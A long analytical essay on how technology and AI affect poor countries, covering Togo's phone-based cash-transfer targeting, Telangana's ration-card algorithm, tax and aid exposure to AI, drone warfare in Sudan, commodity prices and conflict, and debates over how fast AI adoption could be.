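For the next phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Researchers had already trained a model on household surveys from neighbouring countries to estimate wealth from satellite images, and had published an estimate for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square. To find the poorest cantons, Aiken and colleagues averaged the estimates within each canton, weighting each square by its population.

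The second step was to estimate how poor each phone user was. In September 2020 the national statistics office surveyed 8,915 phone users in the poorest cantons about their households and possessions. With their consent, the researchers matched the answers to phone company records, which show whom people called, when, for how long and through which tower, but not what they said. The researchers used machine learning to find patterns that distinguished poorer users from richer ones, such as how often they called at night or used mobile data, and then to score every phone user on the network. The programme could afford to pay the poorest 29%, whose estimated consumption was below about $1.25 a day.

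The scores were rough, accounting for only about 17% of the differences in measured poverty between people (a correlation of 0.41 with the survey's measure). The survey measure was also an estimate, based on 12 facts about a household, and captured about half of the variation in consumption. Much of the model's information was about where people lived, since a version that used only the location of calls reached a correlation of 0.35.

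To collect the money, people dialled a free number and entered their voter ID in a short menu. Those who qualified received their first payment at once through a mobile money service like Kenya's M-Pesa. Women got $15.50 a month and men $13. Between November 2020 and August 2021, the rural programme paid 138,589 people. A study published in 2015 had tested the idea of estimating individual poverty from phone records in Rwanda, so the idea took about five years to affect what Togolese villagers could buy.

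### How many of the poorest it found

Aiken and colleagues, who had helped design the system, compared it with other ways of choosing the same number of people. The table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a hypothetical nationwide one. The figures cover only people or households with a phone.

| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, 100 poorest cantons | Poorest missed, nationwide |
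|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Household survey of possessions | No data | 37% |

Suppose a programme has 29 payments for 100 phone users in these cantons. The machine-learning system would give about 14 of them to people who are among the poorest 29. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would reach about 11 of the poorest 29, and a lottery about 8. The system's other 15 payments may still go to people in poverty, because about three quarters of the rural phone users surveyed lived on less than $1.90 a day.

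The advantage was smaller nationwide, where paying farm workers first would have worked slightly better. Surveying every household would have been more accurate still, but Togo had no time to do that during the pandemic. The scores also lost accuracy quickly. With a model about 18 months out of date, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10–14%, which nearly cancelled the gain over choosing recipients by area.

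Far more people missed out because the model never scored them than because it scored them wrongly. In 2018 and 2019, only 50% of rural adults and 33% of rural women owned a phone. People could borrow a phone, but each needed their own SIM card because a card could register only one voter. More than a quarter of the SIM cards used for registration had made no calls or texts in the preceding months, so the model had no score for them. Using the electoral roll also excluded refugees and migrants, as the research network INCLUDE (2020) pointed out.

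Many people who qualified to apply did not. About 245,000 people tried to register and 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. After adjusting for voters who lived elsewhere, only about 29% of voters in the 100 cantons registered successfully. Better advertising or help with the menu might have reached more poor people than a better model.

### What $14 a month did

The payments had small benefits. GiveDirectly and the government randomly assigned 49,083 eligible people to receive money straight away or from June 2021, without telling the second group that they would be paid. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, interviewed 9,511 of them by phone in May 2021. Those who had received money scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on food security and 0.07 higher on mental health. They worked no less, and the survey found no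 clear effect on their finances or access to health care.

Such small effects are unsurprising. $14 is more than a third of a month's spending for one person living on $1.25 a day, but about 7% for a family of five where each person lives on that amount. The researchers also tried to detect the benefits from phone records alone and mostly found nothing. A government can use phone records to help identify people who are usually poor, but it could not rely on them to learn who has started skipping meals.

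Novissi had paid 819,972 people about $23.9 million across all its phases by March 2021, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (2021). *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (NK, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that Togo's Court of Auditors found payments without a legal basis and breaches of the reporting rules. These complaints concern how officials handled the money, not the model used to choose recipients.

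### Similar programmes since

The Democratic Republic of Congo has also used phone records to choose who receives cash, while Nigeria has used satellite poverty maps and Colombia has used financial records. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in 2023. Phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, compared with 52% for a detailed household survey, 26% for meetings at which villagers chose the poorest, and the 21% expected from a lottery.

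Phone records did only modestly better than chance, but they cost little. If a programme has $10 for each household it considers and spends $5 surveying each one, half the budget is gone before anyone receives a payment. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many households to screen.

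Togo is moving to a household register and a single identity system. Its new programme, ASTRE, pays mostly by mobile phone and is due to grow from 80,000 direct recipients in 2026 to 240,000 in 2028, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). A register should miss fewer people who have no phone, but only if officials visit them and keep entries up to date.

### Rice cards in Telangana

An automated system can also take away help that people already have. In the Indian state of Telangana, poor families hold cards that entitle them to cheap rice. From 2016 officials had to check applicants against Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Because the spelling of names and addresses varies between databases, the system uses machine learning to predict which records belong to the same person.

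The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. An algorithm wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Car owners cannot have a ration card, so officials rejected her application in 2021, while her husband was dying of cancer. She had been entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. After she traced the car's real owner, officials acknowledged the mistake but then rejected her again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much.

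Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered it to check the cancellations in person. By July, officials had processed 205,734 requests and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. Some cancellations predate the software, so it is unclear how many of these errors it caused. The 7.5% could also understate the problem, because most families who lost a card had not asked for a review.

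The state government replied that the old system depended on officials' discretion and encouraged corruption. That may well be true, but under the old system an official visited the house and would have seen that there was no car. Officials could overrule the software only if they gave reasons and evidence, so agreeing with it was easier. People who have never used a computer would struggle to find an error in a database, let alone prove it.

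### Identity, taxes and surveillance

Governments must identify people before paying them, and mistakes in identification can do as much harm as a wrong poverty score. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a family database in the state of Haryana that listed living people as dead, and an attendance app that requires workers on public job schemes to be photographed twice a day or lose their pay.

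Governments can also use predictions to collect money. Kenya's new public health insurance charges people in informal work a percentage of their income. The state does not know these incomes, so it uses a machine-learning model to predict them from questions about how people live and what they own, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The model has 43 variables, including whether the roof is made of tiles or iron sheets. An audit by Lighthouse Reports and its partners found that the model appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and to underestimate the incomes of richer ones, according to iAfrica. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the insurance authority maintains the tool is fair and protects poor households. A farmer whose income is overestimated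 has to pay too much or go without cover.

Better technology can raise tax revenue without estimating anyone's income. In a trial in Ghana, a city gave some of its property tax collectors tablets with digital maps of the buildings to visit. These collectors delivered 27% more bills than the others and brought in about twice as much money. AI could help further by spotting new buildings in satellite images, and the owners would not need to be online to get a bill.

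Phone records that help a government find poor people can also help it find opponents, because they show whom people talk to and where they go. The researchers in Togo replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers. But in August 2020, while Novissi was running, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had targeted a Togolese bishop, a priest and two opposition figures with spyware sold only to governments. In Telangana, Samagra Vedika began as a police tool for profiling people of interest and was only later used for welfare. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, report that few people interviewed in rural Togo minded the government or companies seeing their data, but many worried about what their neighbours would learn.

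### Are poor states' budgets protected?

All of these uses depend on a government having money to spend. AI arguably threatens the budgets of poor states less than those of rich ones. In rich countries, income tax and social contributions, most of which come from wages, supply about half of tax revenue. If AI put many people out of work, these governments would collect less just as they had to pay more in benefits. In Africa, the same taxes supply only about a quarter of revenue on average, because most people work informally. Few African governments pay unemployment benefits.

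The argument is right about the direct loss from wages, though even that loss could be larger than the average suggests. In Kenya, income tax deducted from pay brings in more than a fifth of tax revenue, but only about three million people have formal jobs. Many of them are office workers, whose work is more exposed to AI than farming is.

AI can affect other taxes indirectly. Many African governments collect a large share of their revenue at ports and borders, because it is easier to tax a shipping container than a market stall. A country needs foreign money to buy imports, so if its call centres lose contracts or its migrants send less home, people can afford fewer imports and the government collects less duty and sales tax on them.

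Company taxes often come from a handful of large businesses, such as banks, phone companies, breweries and mines. A mine may pay more tax if AI raises the price of its metal. But if a Kenyan firm replaces its local accountants with a subscription to an American AI service, most of the profit moves abroad, where Kenya has trouble taxing it. Kenya has tried to address this by taxing foreign digital companies at about 3% of their sales in the country. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries with such taxes.

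As Chile found when it lost its nitrate taxes, a state can suffer badly even if it barely taxes wages.

A made-up budget shows how the losses could add up. Suppose a government gets 20% of its revenue from taxes on wages, 35% from taxes on imports, 15% from taxes on companies, 15% from other taxes and 15% from aid. If wage, import and company taxes each bring in 10% less and aid falls by 30%, the government loses 11.5% of its revenue. Aid accounts for 4.5 percentage points of that loss, more than any other source, and wage taxes account for only 2.

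### Aid depends on taxpayers in rich countries

Aid has already been falling, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The main donor countries gave $212 billion in 2024, about 7% less than in 2023 after adjusting for inflation. In mid-2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected that aid would fall another 9–17% that year, and that the aid donors give directly to sub-Saharan Africa would fall 16–28%. Part of the projected fall comes from the closure of the main American aid agency. Britain also plans to cut its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence.

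These cuts matter for the insulation claim because rich states fund aid to poor ones partly from taxes on wages. A European government that was losing income tax and supporting millions of unemployed people would be tempted to cut aid first, since recipients cannot vote there. AI could also make donors richer. They gave about 0.33% of their national income in 2024. If AI doubled that income, aid would double at the same share, but it would fall by about 40% if donors cut the share to 0.1%.

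Togo's payments to villagers depend heavily on outside money. GiveDirectly helped run the rural phase of Novissi, and the World Bank committed $100 million to ASTRE in 2023. According to allAfrica, the Bank signed another five financing agreements with Togo, worth $429 million, in July 2026. Part of the Bank's money for the poorest countries comes from donor governments' budgets.

A village that receives almost nothing from its government has little to lose when the government's budget shrinks. But some of the services that do reach remote places, such as bed nets, vaccines and HIV treatment, are among those that depend most on aid. A family with no phone and no taxable income could therefore lose access to a clinic's medicines because of a budget crisis in a donor country such as Germany.

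### Would states neglect people they do not need?

A more pessimistic argument is that governments look after people because they need them. Healthy, educated workers pay more tax, and rulers who depend on taxpayers have to bargain with them. If machines did the work and a few AI companies paid the taxes, rulers could ignore everyone else without losing revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is said to afflict countries rich in oil.

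Some oil states fit the argument well. Equatorial Guinea began exporting oil in the 1990s, and its average income rose to the level of some European countries. Yet in the 2010s only about half of its children were vaccinated against measles, even though the vaccine costs very little. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely than others to become democracies.

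Other oil states have treated their citizens generously. Kuwait gives its citizens free schooling and health care without taxing their wages. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and did not find that oil generally made them less democratic. The evidence suggests that oil money helps rulers who already face few checks stay in power, but it doesn't show that rulers always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Migrants do most of the manual work in the Gulf but have few rights there.

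Oil is also an imperfect guide to AI. Oil states still need people as soldiers and police, and AI might eventually replace some of them too, which would make rulers more secure than oil money has. But an oil state owns the oil under its soil, while most income from AI would probably go to companies in the United States and China. AI would therefore be more likely to leave Malawi's government short of money and more dependent on its taxpayers than to free it from them. The comparison fits better in countries that export metals used in AI hardware, where royalties could replace other taxes.

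Governments already collect little tax from subsistence farmers, so the argument implies less change for them than for office workers. Governments have sometimes helped these farmers anyway, to win votes, satisfy donors or prevent unrest. Togo plans to concentrate part of ASTRE on its far north, which is among its poorest areas and exposed to armed groups from the Sahel.

Taxing villagers more effectively might give them more influence. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the economist Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign that sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its performance. If AI helps poor states tax people they have never taxed before, some of those people may start asking what they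 get in return.

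## Drones, mineral prices and war

In about two years of Sudan's civil war, armed drones went from a minor weapon to the main cause of civilian deaths. Technology can also lead to violence indirectly, by changing the price of a mineral that armed groups can seize or of a crop that young men grow for a living.

### How drones spread in Sudan

The war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. Both sides first used drones mostly to watch each other, according to ADF's *Sudan War Strategy Shifts to the Air* (2025). Only the army had an air force, but the RSF countered it with anti-aircraft weapons, and both sides then turned to attack drones.

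ACLED, which records conflict events worldwide, counted 515 drone strikes in Sudan in 2025. They killed at least 2,670 people, including fighters. ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) reports that strikes rose 81% from 2024 and deaths rose nearly 600%. That implies about 285 strikes and 380 deaths in 2024, so the average number of deaths per strike rose from between one and two to about five. ACLED recorded at least 198 more strikes in January and February 2026, according to Sky News' *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026). That is at least 99 a month, up from 43 a month in 2025.

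The latest figures for civilians come from the UN Human Rights Office, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026).

| 2026 | Civilians killed in the war | Killed by drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 80% |
| July to October | 840 | about 520 | 62% |
| Total | 2,230 | about 1,630 | 73% |

The UN counts only deaths it can confirm, so the true numbers are probably higher. According to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026), UN staff documented at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October, so the lower share after June does not mean that the drone war was fading.

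Over the whole war, drones have killed far fewer people than older weapons. ACLED had recorded at least 59,000 deaths from the fighting by April 2026, and drone attacks in 2024 and 2025 caused about 5% of them. Neither figure includes people who died of hunger or lack of medical care.

Drones have changed where people are in danger. On 4 December 2025 the RSF struck a kindergarten in Kalogi, a town in South Kordofan, then the people who came to help, then a rural hospital. The attacks killed 114 people, about 60 of them children, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026). In March 2026 the army hit a hospital in East Darfur twice on the first day of the Eid holiday, killing 70 people. In the first half of 2026 the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, where farming families with no other link to the wider economy sell grain and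 buy salt.

Strikes on infrastructure affect many more people than they kill. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the RSF hit electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 Sudanese states. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026* (2026) lists effects including spoiled vaccines, failing water supplies and bakeries short of fuel. These also affect families who have no electricity at home.

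### Who supplied them

Foreign suppliers provided most of the larger drones. allAfrica's *While Washington Calls for an Arms Embargo, Sudan's Arms Market Increases* (2026), an investigation by the Sudanese outlet Ayin, describes a November 2023 contract between the Turkish company Baykar and Sudan's state arms maker. The army was to receive six Bayraktar TB2 combat drones, three ground control stations and 600 warheads for about €110.7 million. The army has also used the more powerful Turkish Akinci and the Iranian Mohajer-6.

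The RSF's larger drones are mostly Chinese models that reached it through networks in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Ayin. A UN fact-finding mission traced supply routes from the UAE through Chad, Libya and the Somali region of Puntland. The UAE denies supplying the RSF. New models have kept arriving. In a satellite photograph of the RSF's main airport from May 2026, analysts identified a drone with a 19-metre wingspan as a Chinese BZK-005, according to Sudan War Monitor's *Sudan's RSF Acquires New Drones and Armored Cars* (2026). Both sides also buy ordinary four-rotor drones and modify them to drop mortar shells or crash into a target.

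Skilled operators came from abroad too. The UN mission estimated that between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors had worked for the RSF, flying drones and training its fighters, according to allAfrica's *Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026). This helps explain why a shortage of complementary equipment and skills has slowed the spread of electricity in Africa but not of drones. A supplier can deliver the aircraft, control station, missiles and pilots together to a single customer who pays for everything.

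### How much of this is AI?

Public evidence suggests that AI has contributed very little to the effects of drones in war so far. A Bayraktar TB2 has an autopilot that keeps it level and on course, but a crew on the ground watches the video and decides when to fire. A person wearing video goggles flies the smallest attack drones, which are cheap because the smartphone industry drove down the price of cameras, batteries and motion sensors. Some long-range drones fly to their target without a pilot, but most of these follow coordinates that somebody entered before launch, which requires satellite navigation but not AI. The UN Human Rights Office (2026) describes Sudan's drones as "high-tech and relatively cheap weapons", and both qualities are mainly due to electronics.

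The African exceptions are few and poorly documented. The policy brief *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) cites a UN report that a branch of Islamic State in West Africa used offline AI tools to help its drones evade detection and jamming. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone able to attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether the drone was operating without that link, or whether it killed anyone.

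The war in Sudan is therefore evidence of how fast a military technology can reach poor people, but only indirect evidence of what AI would do to them. AI could remove two of the remaining constraints on drone use, the need for trained pilots and the need for a radio link that the enemy can jam. Ukrainian and Russian forces already use some drones that lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. If the software became a cheap add-on, the networks that supplied Sudan could presumably supply it too.

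### From Afghanistan to Burkina Faso

The United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in 2001. The time armed drones then took to reach Africa depends on which drones and users are counted.

| Weapon | First use in combat | Use in Africa | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | United States, 2001 | American strikes in Libya and Somalia, 2011 | 10 years |
| Armed drones | United States, 2001 | Nigerian strikes on Boko Haram, 2016 | 15 years |
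| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey, 2016 | Libya, 2019 | 3 years |
| Small drones flown with video goggles, used in large numbers | Ukraine, 2022 | Jihadists in Burkina Faso, 2025 | 3 years |

Comin and Mestieri found average adoption lags of 47 years for electricity, 14 for cellphones and 6 for the internet. Armed drones as a class therefore spread about as fast as cellphones, and recent models have spread faster than the internet.

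The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly drones spread. The civilian lags are averages over dozens of countries, while the table gives the first African users of drones. The lag also depends on the starting date. The United States flew unarmed reconnaissance drones over Vietnam in the 1960s, and counting from then would make the lag about 50 years. By Goxho's figures, only 13 African countries had any drone strikes in 2024, and Sudan and the Sahel accounted for 84% of the 484 recorded. Most of the countries without strikes had no war in which to use drones.

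Drones differ most from power lines in how they spread within countries. *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025) gives the TB2's communications range as up to 150 kilometres. One ground station can therefore cover about 71,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sierra Leone, including any villages there that have waited decades for grid electricity.

Competition among sellers speeds up deliveries. Turkey, China and Iran ask few questions about how buyers will use the drones. Goxho quotes a Malian officer as saying that "with Turkey, we have a speed we don't have elsewhere". Ethiopia's government acquired Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones during the Tigray war, which began in late 2020. By January 2022, one of these drones had bombed a school sheltering displaced families in Dedebit, killing at least 57 people.

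Drones have rarely won these wars. Kurtz and colleagues argue that combat drones give a clear advantage only against an enemy that has no drones or drone defences, fights in the open and has nowhere to hide. In Mali, strikes rose from 21 to 48 in a year, yet after two years the government had reported killing just one important rebel leader. About 60% of the casualties were reportedly civilians, and such deaths help insurgents recruit. In Sudan both sides have drones, and ACLED sees neither as close to victory.

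### Pay and plunder

Wars also need money and recruits, and the supply of both depends partly on prices. Economists describe two opposing mechanisms. Higher civilian wages make fighting less attractive because recruits give up more to join (the opportunity cost effect), while more valuable spoils make it more attractive (the rapacity effect).

Suppose a militia offers a coffee picker $80 a month, and he needs $40 of that to make up for the danger. Joining is then worth $40 to him, so he stays on the farm if it pays $60. If a fall in coffee prices cuts his wage to $30, he joins. He would also join if the farm still paid $60 but the militia captured a mine and could offer him $120.

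Dube and Vargas (2013) found both effects in Colombia. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* compares violence in nearly 1,000 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. World coffee prices fell by 68% from 1997 to 2003, largely because Vietnam and Brazil were growing more. Colombia produces enough coffee that its own war could affect the world price, so Dube and Vargas used other countries' exports to predict that price. They estimate that the fall led to 18% more guerrilla attacks and 31% more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, as the opportunity cost explanation requires.

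Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by 14% more in the average oil-producing municipality than elsewhere. Oil wells employ few people, so the boom did little for local wages, but it gave local governments more revenue that armed groups could extort. There was no clear effect on guerrilla attacks.

Food complicates this because farmers sell it and everyone eats it. *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2020) tracked violence across the continent, in squares about 55 kilometres wide, as world food prices changed over two decades. It separated battles for control of territory from violence to take what others have produced, such as raids and food riots. A typical rise in prices (one standard deviation) reduced battles for territory by roughly 15–20% in areas where people grow food crops, because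 farming paid better than soldiering. But the same rise increased looting there, since harvests were worth more and people who had to buy food were poorer. Both kinds of violence increased in areas that grow no crops. Commercial farmers also reported more theft and assault in surveys when prices were high, which supports this explanation.

For minerals, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) used a grid of the same size in *This Mine Is Mine!* They matched conflict records from 1997 to 2010 with the locations of mines producing 14 minerals, and found that violence near a mine rose when the world price of its mineral rose. They calculate that the mineral boom of those years might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries. Armed groups that captured a mining area then fought more elsewhere, which suggests that income from minerals funded wider wars, in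 addition to mines attracting fights over their control.

The figure of "up to a quarter" is the top of the range, and it comes from comparing places near mines with places further away. The data cover mainly industrial mines, not the many sites where people dig by hand.

Other research supports this pattern but not all of the effect sizes. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments and found that price changes, averaged over all commodities, made no difference to conflict. This was because higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and hand-dug minerals increased it. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) looked at whole countries and found no good evidence that price shocks start new wars. Prices seem to matter more for how much people fight in existing wars.

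### If AI raises the price of minerals

An electronics boom has already helped change who rules some Congolese villages. Tantalum, a metal refined from an ore called coltan, goes into small components that store charge in phones, game consoles and servers. In 2000 its price rose several times over, partly because of demand for consumer electronics. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra collected the histories of villages in eastern Congo and found that armed groups responded by taking control of coltan sites and taxing the output. Some also protected the miners, whose departure would have reduced their revenue. When the gold price rose, armed groups did not tax gold mines in the same way, because gold is easy to hide.

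In April 2024 the M23 rebel group captured Rubaya, an area of eastern Congo that produces about 15% of the world's coltan. UN experts estimated that M23 collected around $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan. The group has political aims and support from Rwanda, so it would probably be fighting at any coltan price, but it could buy more weapons if the price rose.

The danger is much smaller in Zambia. Its copper comes mostly from large industrial mines, and no rebel army is nearby to seize them or extort the local council. A copper boom there is more likely to cause disputes over tax and land than armed conflict. Data centres also take only about 4% of the world's copper, whereas the price quadrupled during the boom that Berman and colleagues studied, so any effect that AI's demand for metals has had on violence should be too small to detect.

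### If AI lowers the price of crops

Farm prices could collapse because factories make substitutes, as happened with indigo, or because AI-bred seeds raise harvests elsewhere. The likely effect on violence depends on who grows the crop and who eats it.

| Price change | Where | What the findings imply |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals become dearer | Near mines that armed groups can reach | More violence |
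| An export crop, such as coffee, becomes cheaper | Where farmers grow it and armed groups recruit | More violence |
| Food becomes cheaper | Where people grow food crops | More battles for territory, less looting |
| Food becomes cheaper | Towns and areas without crops | Less of both |

The last two rows assume that falling prices have the opposite of the effect McGuirk and Burke found for rising prices. Cheaper food would help townspeople and farm labourers who buy most of their food, but it would also make it easier for militias to recruit farmers' sons. Losing the market for an export crop would not help consumers in the same way, because few growers consume the crop. If confectioners stopped buying cocoa, Ghana's cocoa farmers would become poorer, but their sons would be more likely to move to Accra than to take up arms, because no armed group is recruiting in the cocoa belt.

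### Beyond ordinary price swings

All these estimates come from prices that rose and fell within a few years, whereas transformative AI could change some prices permanently. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) explain that after one bad season, a farmer has less to lose by fighting, but the land is worth as much as ever to whoever wins it. If the crop permanently loses its market, the land is worth less too, so there is less reason to fight over it. Estimates from Colombia's coffee slump could therefore overstate the violence that would follow a permanent collapse. By the same logic, a mine is more valuable to capture during a lasting mineral boom than during a brief one.

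Dube and Vargas measure how much more violent coffee areas became than other areas, so their comparison also misses effects shared by the whole country, just as the Kenyan electricity trial missed benefits shared with neighbours. For example, if a government loses so much export revenue that it cannot pay its soldiers, every district may become more dangerous. A mineral boom could instead reduce violence across the country by paying for a stronger army, and Bazzi and Blattman found that rising prices tended to make existing wars shorter and less deadly.

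AI could also weaken the link between farm wages and war. Armed groups in all three studies needed large numbers of recruits, so what a young man could earn elsewhere limited the size of their forces. A group that can buy drones and hire foreign pilots needs fewer recruits, so high coffee prices would do less to hold it back. Money and sources of it, such as mines, would then matter more. In Sudan, gold has helped pay for both armies, and drones have repeatedly struck gold-mining areas.

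## Would much faster AI progress break the historical pattern?

Synthetic indigo, penicillin and armed drones spread only as fast as people could do the research, build the factories and deliver the goods. Much more capable AI might do a lot of that work itself, in which case the lags of the past two centuries would be a poor guide to the next few decades.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AI that could match people at most intellectual work, describes two positions. One is that regulation, legal liability, slow-moving organisations and missing infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. The other is that highly capable systems will learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay their adoption, while competition between companies and countries pushes everyone to hurry.

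### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so they expect it to have large effects, but over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, lists the four stages they describe: researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models; companies turn it into products; people and firms begin to use the products; and organisations, laws and social norms change to make full use of them.

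Each stage has its own speed limit. In his World Bank slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, Narayanan points out that self-driving cars took decades. His example for the final stage is factory electrification. Many owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

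Critics reply that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight without many of them changing how they work. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

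That last example partly undermines the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Most users had never chosen these models themselves, and one change to the product removed the need to. A hospital's staffing rules or a country's land law would be much harder for an outsider to change.

A deeper disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. It is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that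 their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

They have held to this position as AI has advanced. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement, and that even then no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They also announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks.

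Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for people who would use AI themselves. If OpenAI has to send engineers to help American farm-equipment companies and farmers use its models, as they report, a maize grower in Malawi is unlikely to benefit much from a phone number alone. The need to reorganise also slows some indirect effects. Call-centre workers in Cebu keep their jobs for longer if their American clients take years to reorganise. But an indirect effect may require very little reorganisation. Textile printers ruined Bihar's indigo planters by changing supplier while still using their old vats.

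### AI managers and robot factories

The opposing argument is that AI could itself supply the other things people need to benefit from it. Some of what poor places lack is knowledge or skilled labour, and software can provide part of that directly. An AI system could translate a seed company's instructions, keep a village shop's accounts or assess a farmer for a loan. To supply blood for a transfusion or lay a road, it would need to direct physical work, done first by people and later by robots.

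*The industrial explosion*, a post from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. After a few days' training, someone with an earpiece and a camera could wire a house by following an AI's instructions. The post roughly estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years.

| Source of growth in the first stage | Increase in physical output |
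|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

The factors multiply to 12, which *The industrial explosion* rounds down because each factor is uncertain. The threefold gain from better management seems the most doubtful for poor countries. Free consulting raised productivity at Indian textile firms by only 17%, although an AI manager might achieve more because it could stay for years and supervise every worker. This stage would at least make manual labour more valuable, so a family with a son on a building site might benefit.

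In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that such an economy's physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. The estimate is based on input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. A robot needs motors, the motors need copper and steel, and the steel needs ore, furnaces and electricity. Tracing these purchases back shows how much machinery it takes to make more machinery when there are no workers to pay.

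The basic arithmetic resembles that of a savings account:

*Growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − share of machinery that wears out*

In a rich country today, a dollar's worth of machinery and buildings might yield 33 cents of output a year. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of this capital wears out each year, the total stock grows by about 3% a year. Suppose that tireless robot labour raises the yield to a dollar, and that cheaper, less durable machines raise the rate of wear to 10%. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. If people still consume three quarters of output, it grows by 15% a year and takes about five years to double. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the speed of growth would depend on how much people chose to consume as well as on the technology.

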